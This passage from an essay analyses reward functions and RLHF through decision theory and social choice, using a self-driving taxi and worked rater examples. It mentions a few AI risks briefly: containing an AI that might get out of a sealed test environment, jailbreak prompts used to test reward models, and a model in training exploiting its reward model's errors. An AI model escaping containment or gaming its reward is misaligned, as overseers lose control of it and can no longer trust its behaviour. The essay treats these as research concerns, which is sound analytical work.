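The discount may differ from step to step. It can be 0 for a step that ends the run, or lower for an hour on the motorway than for a minute in town. Silviu Pitis argued for this in 2019, finding that a fixed discount cannot capture every preference we might consider rational. Bowling and colleagues describe his work as the first analysis of reinforcement learning's objectives from the standpoint of decision theory.

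Pitis needed several conditions beyond the original four. In *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) derived a similar formula with just one extra condition, *memorylessness*, and then showed how stronger conditions simplify it. The table lists temporal γ-indifference among their conditions.

| Condition added to the four axioms | What it requires | Resulting utility |
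|---|---|---|
| Memorylessness | The past doesn't affect which of two futures is better | r(t) + m(t)u(h), with m(t) above 0 |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Each step scales all differences between futures by one factor, at most 1 | r(t) + γ(t)u(h) |
| Additivity | The past doesn't affect how much better one future is than another | r(t) + u(h) |
| Path-obliviousness | Only the starting and final situations matter | Φ(end) − Φ(start) |

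The last condition holds in chess and tennis, where only the result counts, but not in figure skating. It would hold for the taxi only if the designer didn't care how the taxi reached the airport. The whole return would then be a change in potential, like the extra rewards in potential-based shaping.

The theorem also offers a way to find the rewards and discounts. Suppose the designer's indifference points show that one charging stop has a utility of −1 and two in a row have a utility of −1.9. Since −1.9 = −1 + γ · (−1), the discount for a charging stop is 0.9. Bowling and colleagues give an algorithm along these lines, which compares every possible step, and every step repeated twice, with the best and the worst of them. This is practical for a small board game but not for a taxi, because almost every camera image would be a new observation and the designer would have to answer questions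 about each one.

### Goals that need a memory

In 2021 David Abel and six co-authors gave simple examples of goals that no Markov reward can express. Bowling and colleagues discuss one with two situations and two actions in each, where a policy is acceptable only if it takes different actions in the two situations. The taxi would have such a goal if people living along its route asked it not to use the same road in both directions. It can take the river road or the hill road each way, so two policies are acceptable (out by the river and back by the hill, or the reverse) and two are not.

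Suppose the return journey earns a reward of b(river) by the river road and b(hill) by the hill road. If the taxi went out by the river road, only the hill road is acceptable for the return, so b(hill) must be higher than b(river). If it went out by the hill road, b(river) must be higher than b(hill). No pair of numbers satisfies both conditions. Changing the rewards for the outward journey doesn't help, because they are the same whichever way the taxi returns. Discounting doesn't help either, because it multiplies both return rewards by the same factor.

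This goal satisfies the first four axioms, since it can be represented by a utility of 1 for a round trip on two roads and 0 for a round trip on one road. It violates the fifth because the better road back depends on the road taken out. In 2022, Abel and his co-authors published a way to fix this by adding the missing information to the description of the situation. If "at the airport" becomes two situations, "at the airport, came by the river" and "at the airport, came by the hill", a reward of 1 for changing roads expresses the goal. Counting near misses would fix the earlier example in the same way.

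The number of situations grows quickly as more history is remembered. A taxi that remembers its last ten choices between two roads has 1,024 versions of every situation. Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, derives the smallest memory sufficient for problems with a fixed end. The construction merges two histories if they lead to the same physical situation, the decision maker is indifferent between them whatever plan follows, and that indifference persists after any further step. For the residents' request, all outward journeys by the river merge into one, so the taxi needs to remember only one choice.

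Memory doesn't help with the other example from 2021, in which the designer objects to what a policy would do in a situation it never reaches. She might insist that a taxi use the left lane of a certain tunnel, even though its route never goes through the tunnel. A policy that would use the right lane there produces the same histories as one that would use the left, so any utility function over histories gives the two policies the same value. Bowling and colleagues treat this as a conflict with their assumption that goals concern what happens, rather than with an axiom. If she cares about the lane because a road closure might one day send the taxi through the tunnel, the lottery should include that chance, and the two policies then differ.

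A designer who knows exactly which policy she wants can avoid these difficulties. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh point out that a reward of +1 for each action the policy would take and −1 for any other makes that policy optimal. But she would have to know the policy before training began. The reward would also give little information about which failures are worse, since it penalises every departure from the policy equally. In *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Subramani, Williams and colleagues argue that a reward should rank all policies correctly, because training often fails to find the best one.

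### A limit on an average

Some wishes violate one of the original four axioms. Adding memory can't make a reward represent them, because no single utility function matches the designer's ranking, even of whole histories.

Suppose the designer wants the taxi to be as punctual as possible without exceeding an allowance for average energy use. Let r1 be the minutes it saves on a trip and r2 the energy left over from the allowance, in kilowatt-hours. The taxi should maximise the average of r1 while keeping the average of r2 at 0 or above. Engineers call this a *constrained* problem. The taxi can drive in three ways.

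| Driving style | (r1, r2) on its own | (r1, r2) when mixed half and half with slow driving |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Fast | (2, −1) | (1, 0) |
| Slow | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

On its own, steady driving is better than fast driving, which exceeds the allowance. When the taxi mixes each with slow driving, both mixtures stay within the allowance and the one with fast driving saves more time, so it is better. This reversal violates independence. Continuity also fails. Steady driving uses exactly its allowance, so adding any chance of fast driving makes the mixture unacceptable, and no mixture of the two is exactly as good as a mediocre style that scores (0, 0).

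A common workaround is to give energy a weight λ and maximise r1 + λ · r2. The three styles then score 1 for steady, 2 − λ for fast and λ for slow. Fast driving is best if λ is below 1, slow driving is best if λ is above 1, and all three tie if λ is exactly 1. So no weight makes steady driving, or an equal split of time between fast and slow, the only best choice, although either would save a minute on average within the allowance. According to Bowling and colleagues, Csaba Szepesvári showed in 2020 that weighting the rewards in this way cannot solve constrained problems in general.

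Constraints can also make a plan inconsistent over time. Bowling and colleagues acknowledge that someone might reject independence, but find it much harder to reject one of its consequences, *sequential consistency*, which requires that whichever continuation is better if a situation might arise is still better once it has arisen. Suppose half of all trips go by motorway, where the taxi can drive steadily or fast, and the rest go through town, where it must drive slowly. Before a trip, the better plan is to drive fast if the trip goes by motorway, since this averages (1, 0) rather than (0.5, 0.5). Once the taxi is on the motorway, driving fast is certain to exceed the allowance. If the designer applies the limit from that point on, she now prefers steady driving, because she had preferred fast driving only while the trip might still have gone through town.

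She could reply that the town trips do happen, on other days or with other taxis, and that she cares about the fleet's total. An energy allowance is often a limit on that total. But then the outcome she values is the fleet's whole day, and a utility function over days can subtract a large penalty whenever the total exceeds the allowance. The limit applies to the actual total instead of its average, and all four axioms hold. As with F1 and the X-ray classifier, the formal reading works for the whole collection of cases but not for each case separately, so a taxi on the motorway would need to know how much energy the others had used.

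### Safety before everything else

Other designers want the taxi to compare crash risks first and consider punctuality and energy only to break ties, so that no gain in either can make up for any increase in the risk of a crash. This preference violates continuity. A punctual trip is better than a late one, and a late trip is better than a crash, so continuity requires some chance of a crash at which a gamble between a punctual trip and a crash is exactly as good as the late trip. No such chance exists here, because the gamble is better than the late trip if the chance of a crash is zero and worse if it is anything above zero.

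Melvin Hausner showed in the 1950s that without continuity, the other three axioms still give an expected utility, but it consists of several numbers instead of one. We compare these in *lexicographic* order, as when we alphabetise words, going on to the second number only if the first are equal. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, extend Hausner's result to agents that act repeatedly, and show that two numbers are enough if there is one catastrophic outcome and continuity holds among the rest.

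In their scheme, a safe outcome with an ordinary utility of v gets (0, v), and a crash gets (−1, 0). Averaged over a lottery, the first number is minus the probability of a crash. A route with a one-in-a-million crash risk therefore beats a route with a risk of two in a million, however much faster the second is. For a step e that neither causes a crash nor ends the trip, followed by a lottery h over what happens next, the utility is

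u(e·h) = (u₁(h), (1 + u₁(h)) · r(e) + γ(e)u₂(h)).

Since u₁ is minus the crash probability, 1 + u₁ is the probability that the rest of the trip is safe, and the reward for the current step is multiplied by that probability. Suppose the taxi earns 5 now, then faces a 10% chance of a crash and otherwise earns 20, without discounting. Then u₁ is −0.1 and the second number is 0.9 · 5 + 0.9 · 20 = 22.5.

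Shakerinava and colleagues prove that lexicographic problems, like ordinary ones, always have a best policy that depends only on the current situation, involves no randomness, and is best wherever the taxi starts. Constrained problems can lack such a policy. However, the proof assumes a discount below 1 on each of the numbers, and the formula above doesn't discount later crashes, so the proof doesn't directly cover the safety-first case.

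A designer who gave safety strict priority would never let the taxi leave the depot, because a parked taxi has the lowest crash risk. Even among policies that drive, two crash risks are hardly ever exactly equal, so punctuality and energy use would almost never affect the choice. Shakerinava and colleagues concede that strict priorities suit only aims that nobody would trade off, and that such aims may be uncommon. One application they suggest is keeping an AI system inside a sealed test environment, where a designer might well prefer a system that does nothing to one that could get out.

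Some lexicographic algorithms allow a little slack in the higher priorities, but this can make preferences cyclic, which violates transitivity. Suppose the designer prefers the safer of two routes unless their crash risks differ by no more than one in a million, in which case she prefers the faster one. Three routes have crash risks of 1, 1.8 and 2.6 in a million and take 40, 30 and 20 minutes. She prefers the 30-minute route to the 40-minute one, and the 20-minute route to the 30-minute one, because the risks in each pair differ by only 0.8 in a million. But she prefers the 40-minute route to the 20-minute one, because their risks differ by 1.6 in a million.

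In a known environment, an ordinary reward can sometimes produce the same ranking as a strict priority. If the routes' crash risks differ by at least one in a million and their other merits by at most 20 points, a crash penalty of just over 20 million points always puts the safer route first. The penalty would be too small in a city where the risks were closer together.

### Penalties on variance

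A cautious designer who wants the taxi's results to be predictable might maximise the mean of its points minus their variance. An even chance of 0 or 4 points has a mean of 2 and a variance of 4, so it scores −2. A guaranteed 0 points scores 0 and ranks higher, even though the gamble never gives her fewer points and gives her more half the time.

This ranking also violates independence. A certain 4 scores 4, so it ranks above a certain 0. Mixing each half and half with a certain 0 turns the first into the gamble that scores −2 and leaves the second unchanged, which reverses their order.

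Bowling and colleagues trace the problem with variance to the fifth axiom instead. In their example, chance gives the agent 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the agent then chooses to add 0 or 1. If it always adds 1, its total is 1 or 2, with a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. If it adds the opposite of what chance gave, its total is always 1. With a penalty of c times the variance, the second policy is better when c is above 2, because 1.5 − 0.25c is then below 1. The agent must remember what chance gave to follow this policy, and they conclude that adding memory overcomes the violation of the axiom.

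With memory, a reward can make that policy the best one. But no reward can reproduce the designer's whole ranking of lotteries, because their ranking of the gamble on 0 or 4 violates independence even in a single step, where there is nothing to remember.

None of this prevents a reward from representing caution. A designer can apply a concave utility function to the total points R, such as u = 1 − e^(−R). If a step earns x points and the rest of the run earns R, then

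1 − e^(−(x + R)) = (1 − e^(−x)) + e^(−x) · (1 − e^(−R)).

This is the form the five axioms give, with a reward of 1 − e^(−x) and a discount of e^(−x), as long as x isn't negative. If x is negative, the discount exceeds 1, which memorylessness allows but temporal γ-indifference doesn't. A designer with this utility function is very cautious. She values an even chance of 0 or 4 points only as highly as a certain 0.67, though she still accepts gambles that can't lose her points.

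Most concave functions don't split up this way. If utility is the square root of the total, an extra point adds 1 when the taxi has no points and about 0.05 when it has 100. This preference satisfies the four axioms but not the fifth, so the reward has to depend on the running total. Haskell notes that researchers who study risk-sensitive decisions have added the total to the description of the situation for this reason.

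### Several goals at once

Suppose the designer scores the taxi on punctuality, x, and energy saving, y, and uses the formula u = xy because she wants both. One driving style gives (2, 0) and another gives (0, 2). Each has a utility of 0, so choosing between them by coin toss gives an average utility of 0. But the average outcome is (1, 1), which has a utility of 1.

Only the average utility is an expected utility. If the designer instead applies the formula to the averages of x and y, the coin toss ranks above both styles, which the independence axiom rules out. The two calculations agree for every lottery only if the formula is a weighted sum, possibly plus a constant. With u = x + y, for example, both give 2.

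Someone who will take the taxi only once gains nothing from its average performance over other trips, so the average utility is the right quantity for her. But if x and y are averages over a month of trips, the designer may want a mixture of punctual days and economical days. The outcome is then the whole month, and the designer can apply the formula to it without violating any of the four axioms.

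Even a sum of two goals can violate the fifth axiom. Suppose the designer discounts punctuality by 0.5 per step and energy by 0.9. One future is worth 1 for punctuality and 0 for energy, and another is worth 0 for punctuality and 0.8 for energy, so the first is better. One step earlier, discounting makes them worth 0.5 and 0.72, so the second is better. The sum has no Markov reward, even though each goal has one, because adding the same step before both futures reverses their order. Bowling and colleagues cite a 2022 proof by Pitis and two co-authors that some problems with several objectives cannot be reduced to a single objective.

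### Training for the worst case

Engineers often don't know what conditions a system will face, so they train it to do as well as possible in the worst of them. Suppose the taxi may drive on dry or icy roads. One driving style has an expected return of 4 on dry roads and 0 on ice, another has 0 on dry roads and 4 on ice, and a third has 1 on both. Their worst-case returns are 0, 0 and 1, so the third ranks highest.

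No probability of ice gives this ranking. If the probability is q, the first two styles have expected returns of 4(1 − q) and 4q. At least one of these is always 2 or more, which is higher than the third style's return of 1. The ranking also violates independence. Tossing a coin between the first two styles gives an expected return of 2 in either weather, so the coin toss ranks above the third style even though each of the first two ranks below it.

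The coin toss is the best policy in the worst case, and it is also one of the best policies for someone who believes ice has a 50% probability. So the policy from worst-case training can look like the choice of an expected utility maximiser with pessimistic beliefs. But these beliefs depend on the rewards, not on evidence about the weather. If the first style earned 8 on dry roads instead of 4, the matching probability of ice would rise from one half to two thirds.

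A designer could go further and judge each policy by its worst possible outcome, however unlikely. Every policy with any chance of a serious crash would then get the same score, so the scoring would not favour careful driving by the taxi.

### Irrational wishes or demanding axioms

One reply to these examples is that the wishes are irrational, so it doesn't matter that a reward can't express them. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh defend independence by imagining that the coin has already been tossed but the result is still hidden. If it landed heads, both gambles give the same thing, so the chooser should think only about tails, where her choice determines which option she gets. Bowling and colleagues add that the many experiments in which people choose inconsistently don't refute the hypothesis, because having a goal is different from how one behaves in pursuing it.

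The opposite reply is that the axioms are too demanding. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, warn that anyone who writes down a Markov reward forces the goal to fit all five axioms, and should consider whether that is appropriate. They draw on the philosopher Ruth Chang's argument that some values, such as happiness and justice, may not be comparable. The taxi's designer may have no view on how many kilowatt-hours would justify a one-in-a-million increase in a cyclist's risk of injury. The completeness axiom requires her to have one, and her reward function will set a figure for this trade-off whether or not she has thought about it.

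Independence rules out letting caution about one part of a gamble depend on the other parts, as many people do when they place a special value on certainty in Allais's example. It still allows some sensitivity to risk, since the exponential utility above is risk-sensitive and satisfies every axiom. Abel and colleagues also refer to the Allais paradox, but their claim that independence rejects risk-sensitive objectives is too broad.

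Neither reply is right about every wish. Maximising mean minus variance can mean rejecting free points, and it is hard to see why anyone would defend it once they noticed this. It is a rough formula for caution, which a concave utility expresses better. The energy limit and the product of two goals seem reasonable, and their conflict with the independence axiom largely disappears when the outcome is a fleet's day or a month of trips instead of a single trip. Putting safety strictly first means leaving the taxi parked, which few people who state that priority would accept.

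The axioms are hardest to defend when the designer lacks something they assume she has. If she has no idea how likely ice is, or how to compare energy with a cyclist's safety, it isn't irrational of her to say so. Any single number she writes down will then be more precise than her preferences.

### Other languages for goals

Rewards are only one way to specify a machine's objective. Subramani and colleagues compare 17 ways. They count one as at least as expressive as another if, in every environment with finitely many situations and actions, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. They conclude that none of the 17 is both dominantly expressive and straightforward to optimise with current techniques. Several can each express a task that the others cannot, so the 17 can't be placed in a single order from least to most expressive.

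One of these is the *reward machine*, which has a fixed set of internal modes and switches between them as events occur. For the residents' request, it would have one mode for "went out by the river" and another for "went out by the hill", each with its own reward for the way back. Another is *linear temporal logic*. The designer writes a formula such as "always stay out of the bus lane and eventually reach the airport", and the objective is the probability that a run satisfies it. That probability is the average of a number that is 1 for runs that satisfy the formula and 0 for the others, so the formal reading still applies. Temporal logic gives up only the fifth axiom, while limits on averages and strict priorities give up the single expected utility as well.

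What a reward can express also depends on which discounts are allowed. Subramani and colleagues treat long-run average reward as a separate way to specify objectives, because their standard Markov reward has a fixed discount below 1. Bowling and colleagues allow a discount of 1 and compare policies over ever longer runs, so their theorem also covers long-run average reward.

Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare rewards to sentences and the designer's ranking of policies to their meaning. A reward of 7 means nothing on its own, and two reward functions mean the same thing if they produce the same ranking. Their survey lists constrained, lexicographic and risk-sensitive objectives among the languages that can express more than a Markov reward, and they leave open which axioms a theory of goals should have.

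The choice of language matters even when engineers don't write the reward themselves. Many methods train a model to predict a reward from people's judgements, and Subramani and colleagues point out that these methods usually assume the reward is Markov. If people along the taxi's route want it to return by a different road, such a method can't learn this from any number of their complaints unless the model's input includes the road the taxi took on the way out.

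## A language model tuned on human ratings

Pretraining teaches a language model to predict text, but chatbot users want good answers. Nobody has written down a reward function for good answers, so developers estimate one from people's choices. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to train a *reward model*, which assigns a numerical reward to any answer, and then train the language model to produce answers with a high reward.

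The language model's objective is its average reward minus a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. The average looks like an expected utility, but whether it is one depends on where the rewards come from, what the penalty does and how the training method rescales the rewards.

### From choices to rewards

Most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every answer y has a reward r(y), and that raters choose A over B with probability

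P(A over B) = e^(r(A)) / (e^(r(A)) + e^(r(B))).

If the two rewards are equal, raters choose each answer half the time. With a gap of 1, 73% choose the answer with the higher reward, and with a gap of 3, 95% do. Developers fit the rewards to minimise the log loss on the raters' actual choices, so a reward model is a classifier that predicts which answer a rater will pick.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) sets out what this assumes about choice. A rater comparing two answers in effect adds random noise of a particular kind to each answer's reward, then picks the answer with the higher total. All raters share the same rewards, so the model treats disagreement between them as noise. Putting every answer on one scale also assumes that preferences are complete and transitive. If raters choose A over B by 3 to 1 and B over C by 2 to 1, the model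 implies that they choose A over C by 6 to 1.

A group's preferences can be impossible to represent with a single reward for each answer. Suppose a third of raters rank the answers A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three answers the same reward and predicts an even split on every pair. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that individuals' mistakes also often follow patterns that random noise doesn't capture, for example when a choice depends on how the options are framed.

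The gaps between rewards are also hard to interpret as differences in utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities come from choices between gambles, but raters only compare definite answers. Suppose 73% of raters choose A over B, and 73% choose B over C. The three rewards are then equally spaced. If they are utilities, raters should be indifferent between getting B for certain and tossing a coin between A and C. The ratings don't test this, and raters might well prefer B.

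For example, C might contain a wrong dose that 27% of raters overlook. The gap between B and C would then measure how hard the mistake is to spot, not how much harm it could do. If every rater prefers an answer without a typo to the same answer with one, the fitted gap between them grows without limit unless the developers add a term to limit it. A typo could therefore reduce the reward more than a dangerous dose does.

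### What pooling loses

Suppose a student asks a chatbot how to pay for university. Answer A gives general tips, and answer B explains the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Sixty raters come from well-off families and value A at 1 and B at 0. Forty come from poorer families and value A at 0 and B at 3. Each always picks their favourite, so 60% of the choices are for A and the fitted rewards satisfy

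r(A) − r(B) = ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41.

The mean utility of A is 0.6 · 1 + 0.4 · 0 = 0.6, and that of B is 0.6 · 0 + 0.4 · 3 = 1.2. The reward model scores A higher even though B has twice the mean utility. If the forty valued B at 1 instead of 3, they would make the same choices, but A would have the higher mean utility, by 0.6 to 0.4. No method that uses only the choices can rank A and B correctly in both cases.

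The Pell Grant example comes from *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023), which also proves the general result. The paper calls anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the rater's income, *hidden context*. In some cases the fitted rewards do rank answers by mean utility, for example when people's utilities vary around the mean independently and in the same way for every answer. That condition fails here, because people differ much more over the grant than over the general tips.

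Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that, with enough data and a flexible enough reward model, the fitted rewards rank answers in the same order as their *Borda counts*. An answer's Borda count is its average chance of winning against the other answers in the sample, and is named after Jean-Charles de Borda's eighteenth-century voting rule. The rankings match because, at the minimum of the loss, the model's predicted average win rate for each answer must equal the actual one. The predicted rate rises with the answer's reward, so an answer with a higher win rate must have a higher reward.

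The Borda count depends on which other answers are in the sample. Suppose the developers add B′, a slightly clumsier paraphrase of B. The sixty rank the answers A, B, B′, and the forty rank them B, B′, A.

| Answer | Wins against the other two | Borda count | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% against B, 60% against B′ | 60% | 1.24 |
| B | 40% against A, 100% against B′ | 70% | 1.55 |
| B′ | 40% against A, 0% against B | 20% | 0 |

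B now has a higher reward than A, although nobody has changed their mind about either. Halpern and colleagues warn that near-duplicates are especially common in this setting, because developers sample the answers from a language model that often produces the same content in different words.

The result also depends on how developers prepare the data. Many replace the split on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting the reward model, treating the minority as noise. A beats both other answers in a majority vote, so it moves back into first place. Halpern and colleagues identify this procedure as another voting rule, the Copeland rule, which ranks candidates by the number of pairwise contests they win.

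The Borda count also gives raters a reason to lie. If the sixty claimed to prefer B′ to B, the Borda counts would be 60% for A, 40% for B and 50% for B′, and their favourite would win.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that an answer's Borda count is the average, over raters, of its percentile rank among all the answers. This is an expected value, so the formal reading still holds. The utility is odd, though, because an answer's percentile changes whenever someone adds another answer to the sample. Percentiles also give little weight to very strong preferences, which hurts the low-income students, but Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could also be dangerous.

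### Adding up utilities instead

Economists have a well-known argument for adding up utilities. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, considered an observer who ranks lotteries on behalf of a group. As Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, states the result, suppose that everyone's preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, that the observer's do too, and that she is indifferent between two lotteries whenever everyone in the group is. Then her utility function must be

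W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ + b,

where uᵢ is person i's utility function and aᵢ is a fixed weight. If she also prefers any lottery that is better for someone and worse for nobody, the weights are positive.

The condition on indifference means W can depend only on the list of people's expected utilities. Tossing a coin between two lotteries gives each person the average of their two utilities, and gives the observer the average of hers. So W at the average of two lists must equal the average of W at those lists, and only a weighted sum plus a constant has this property. Adding B′ to the sample can't change the order of A and B under such a sum.

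With equal weights, answer A gets 60 · 1 = 60 and answer B gets 40 · 3 = 120, so B ranks first. But the theorem doesn't imply equal weights. Harsanyi argued for them separately, on the grounds that an impartial person would choose as if she had the same chance of being anyone. Mongin notes that deriving classical utilitarianism requires a further condition of symmetry between people.

Equal weights also mean little until we fix each person's scale, which the axioms leave open. If we divide the forty raters' utilities by 3, B gets only 40 and A wins. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* reports a related worry among philosophers, which John Broome calls "the standard objection". The utilities represent preferences between gambles, so unless we can connect them to well-being, the theorem may not support utilitarianism.

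Developers could ask raters for scores instead of comparisons. If the scores were true utilities, fitting them by least squares would recover the mean utility. But one person's 7 out of 10 may be another's 9, and a rater who knew the scores would be averaged could exaggerate. Comparisons avoid this exaggeration because they don't record strength of preference.

### Choosing the voting rule deliberately

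If fitting a reward model amounts to holding an election, developers could choose the voting rule deliberately. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) argues that methods from social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, should help decide who gives feedback, what kind they give and how developers combine it. Halpern and colleagues make a similar case. Voting theory can't determine which rule is morally right, but it shows what each rule prioritises. The Borda count, for instance, favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that a narrow majority loves, and critics think this rewards blandness.

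*Nash learning* is an alternative that doesn't rely on a single reward. It looks for a policy whose answers raters would choose at least half the time against those of any other policy. In the example of the three groups whose majority preferences form a cycle, that policy would give each answer a third of the time. No utility function can represent a cyclic ranking, and the method doesn't assume one exists.

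Another option is to keep the reward model but record disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that output a range of possible rewards for each answer. They tested them on a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, in which half the comparisons ask which answer is more helpful and half ask which is less harmful. They then used *jailbreaks*, prompts written to trick a model into giving a harmful answer, and counted how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one.

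| Reward model | Harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Trained on harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Trained on both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Trained on both, range of rewards, judged by the bottom 1% of the range | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The model trained only on harmlessness was no better than chance at judging helpfulness. Pooling the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons gave poor results on jailbreaks. Judging answers by their worst plausible reward improved those results but made helpfulness slightly worse. This last method is more cautious than averaging because it scores each answer by a quantile, the bottom 1% of its range of plausible rewards, rather than by an expectation.

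### Whether ratings are preferences at all

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that all these methods have the wrong target. Raters in RLHF mostly judge which response follows the instructions better, or which is less harmful, rather than report which one they want. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call these "goodness-of-a-kind" judgements. A rater may find a refusal less harmful and still want the answer. On this view, the ratings are evidence about a standard, and an AI system should follow the standards that suit its role, such as those of a good assistant. The people the system affects should agree on those standards.

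Most users might say they would enjoy a model that reproduces copyrighted stories, but that doesn't mean most think it should do so. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might deserve a veto. For harmful content, they suggest giving more weight to the people it is most likely to hurt. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) takes up their argument and adds that the ratings don't update as users and society change.

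The objection changes what a 60–40 split means. If the question is whether an answer follows the instructions, the 40% may be wrong, and pooling the ratings works like averaging several measurements of the same length. How strongly each rater prefers an answer then doesn't matter. But both groups in the Pell Grant example are right about what helps them, and a standard of helpfulness doesn't determine which group to help. Even with such a standard, training on a single reward requires a rate for trading helpfulness against harmlessness. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept a single reward for narrow tasks, such as planning a trip or solving maths homework, where people are willing to weigh one value against another.

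The objection further weakens the preference reading, because a reward that tracks a standard isn't anyone's utility function, though it may be a good guide for training.

### The penalty for changing the model

Developers don't train the language model on average reward alone, and they would have a reason not to even if the rewards were perfect. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) explain in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that the best policy for that objective would always give the single answer with the highest reward. Researchers had already seen models trained this way become repetitive and less fluent, in tasks from translation to writing stories.

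The usual objective therefore includes a *KL penalty*. For a given prompt it is

J(π) = Σ π(y) · r(y) − β · Σ π(y) · ln(π(y)/π₀(y)),

where π(y) is the probability that the model gives answer y, π₀(y) is the probability under a *reference model*, usually the model before this stage of training, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far π has moved from π₀. It is zero if the two are the same and positive otherwise.

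The best policy has a simple formula. Define

π*(y) = π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β) over all answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives r(y) = β · ln(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β · ln Z. Putting this into the objective and cancelling π₀ leaves

J(π) = β · ln Z − β · Σ π(y) · ln(π(y)/π*(y)).

The last sum is the divergence of π from π*. It is never negative and is zero only when π = π*, so π* is the best policy and its score is β · ln Z.

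Now suppose there are two answers with rewards of 1 and 0, the reference model gives each half the time, and β = 1.

| Chance of the better answer | Average reward | KL penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.69 | −0.69 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 73% | 0.73 | 0.11 | 0.62 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| 100% | 1 | 0.69 | 0.31 |

The formula gives the better answer a probability of e/(e + 1), or 73%. This policy scores 0.62, twice as much as always giving the better answer.

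An expected utility maximiser never strictly gains by randomising, because the value of a random choice between two options is an average of their values and can't exceed the higher one. Under J, always giving the better answer scores 0.31 and always giving the worse one scores −0.69. Mixing them 73 to 27 scores 0.62, but would score 0.04 if J were an expected utility. The objective therefore violates independence, and the formal reading fails for lotteries over answers.

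Korbak and colleagues write J as an average of a single number per answer, r(y) − β · ln(π(y)/π₀(y)). But this number isn't a utility, because it changes with the policy. For the better answer, it is 0.31 if the model always gives that answer and 0.62 if the model gives it 73% of the time.

### Why anyone would want the penalty

A user who asks one question gains nothing from a 27% chance of getting the worse answer. Korbak and colleagues still value variety, and think nobody would want a model that gave only the single best text, even if the reward were perfect. They concede that the single best output may be preferable in translation or summarising. Someone who asks for ten cat names wants different ones, but the outcome is then the whole list, and an ordinary utility function over lists can reward variety.

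The penalty also protects against errors in the reward model. Korbak and colleagues note that a reward model is always a stand-in for what people want, and that a language model in training can exploit its mistakes. The reward model is most likely to misjudge answers unlike those the raters saw, and the KL penalty steers the language model away from such answers. On this view, the penalty is a training aid and doesn't need to represent anyone's preferences.

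The weaker the penalty, the more often the best policy gives the answer that a small majority of raters prefer. In the Pell Grant example with two answers, the reward gap is ln 1.5. If the reference policy gives both answers equally often and β = 1, the best policy gives answer A 60% of the time, which is the share of raters who prefer it. With β = 0.1, it gives A 98% of the time. Halpern and colleagues warn that a weak penalty can similarly magnify a small error in combining the ratings.

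### Reading the objective as a Bayesian update

Korbak and colleagues conclude that expected reward is the wrong way to think about this objective. The formula for π* has the same form as Bayes' rule, which updates probabilities on evidence by multiplying each prior probability by how likely the evidence would be if that possibility were true, then rescaling so that the results add up to 1. Here π₀ acts as the prior and e^(r(y)/β) as the likelihood of the evidence.

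In the two-answer example, subtracting 1 from both rewards makes them 0 and −1 without changing the best policy. The evidence terms are then 1 and e⁻¹ = 0.37. Multiplying by the prior of one half gives 0.5 and 0.18, and rescaling gives 73% and 27%. Maximising J is the same as bringing the model as close as possible to this updated distribution. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) restates the proof for systems that act over many steps.

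The reading is most natural when the reward is the logarithm of a real probability. Suppose a classifier gives one text a 90% chance of being inoffensive and another a 30% chance, and the reward is the logarithm of that chance. With an even prior and β = 1, the best policy produces the first text 75% of the time and the second 25%. These are the probabilities that the reference model produced each text, given that the text is inoffensive. When the reward comes from human comparisons, the "evidence" is only a convention, because nobody has observed anything that has probability e^(r(y)/β).

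Korbak and colleagues also point to results showing that training on reward without the KL term makes models degenerate, while methods that bring a model close to a target distribution without reinforcement learning do about as well as the standard method. They infer that the success comes from matching the distribution rather than from maximising reward. One of these alternative methods measures the divergence in the opposite direction, as an average over texts from the target distribution. Apart from a constant, that is the log loss from pretraining, so the objective has the form of an expected utility, unlike that of the standard method.

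Korbak and colleagues admit that the Bayesian reading has limits. It doesn't explain why reward rises roughly linearly with the square root of the divergence during training, and it gives developers little help in choosing settings such as β. Anyone who adopts it also has to justify the choice of target distribution, instead of saying whose utility the objective represents.

### Independence for chance but not for choice

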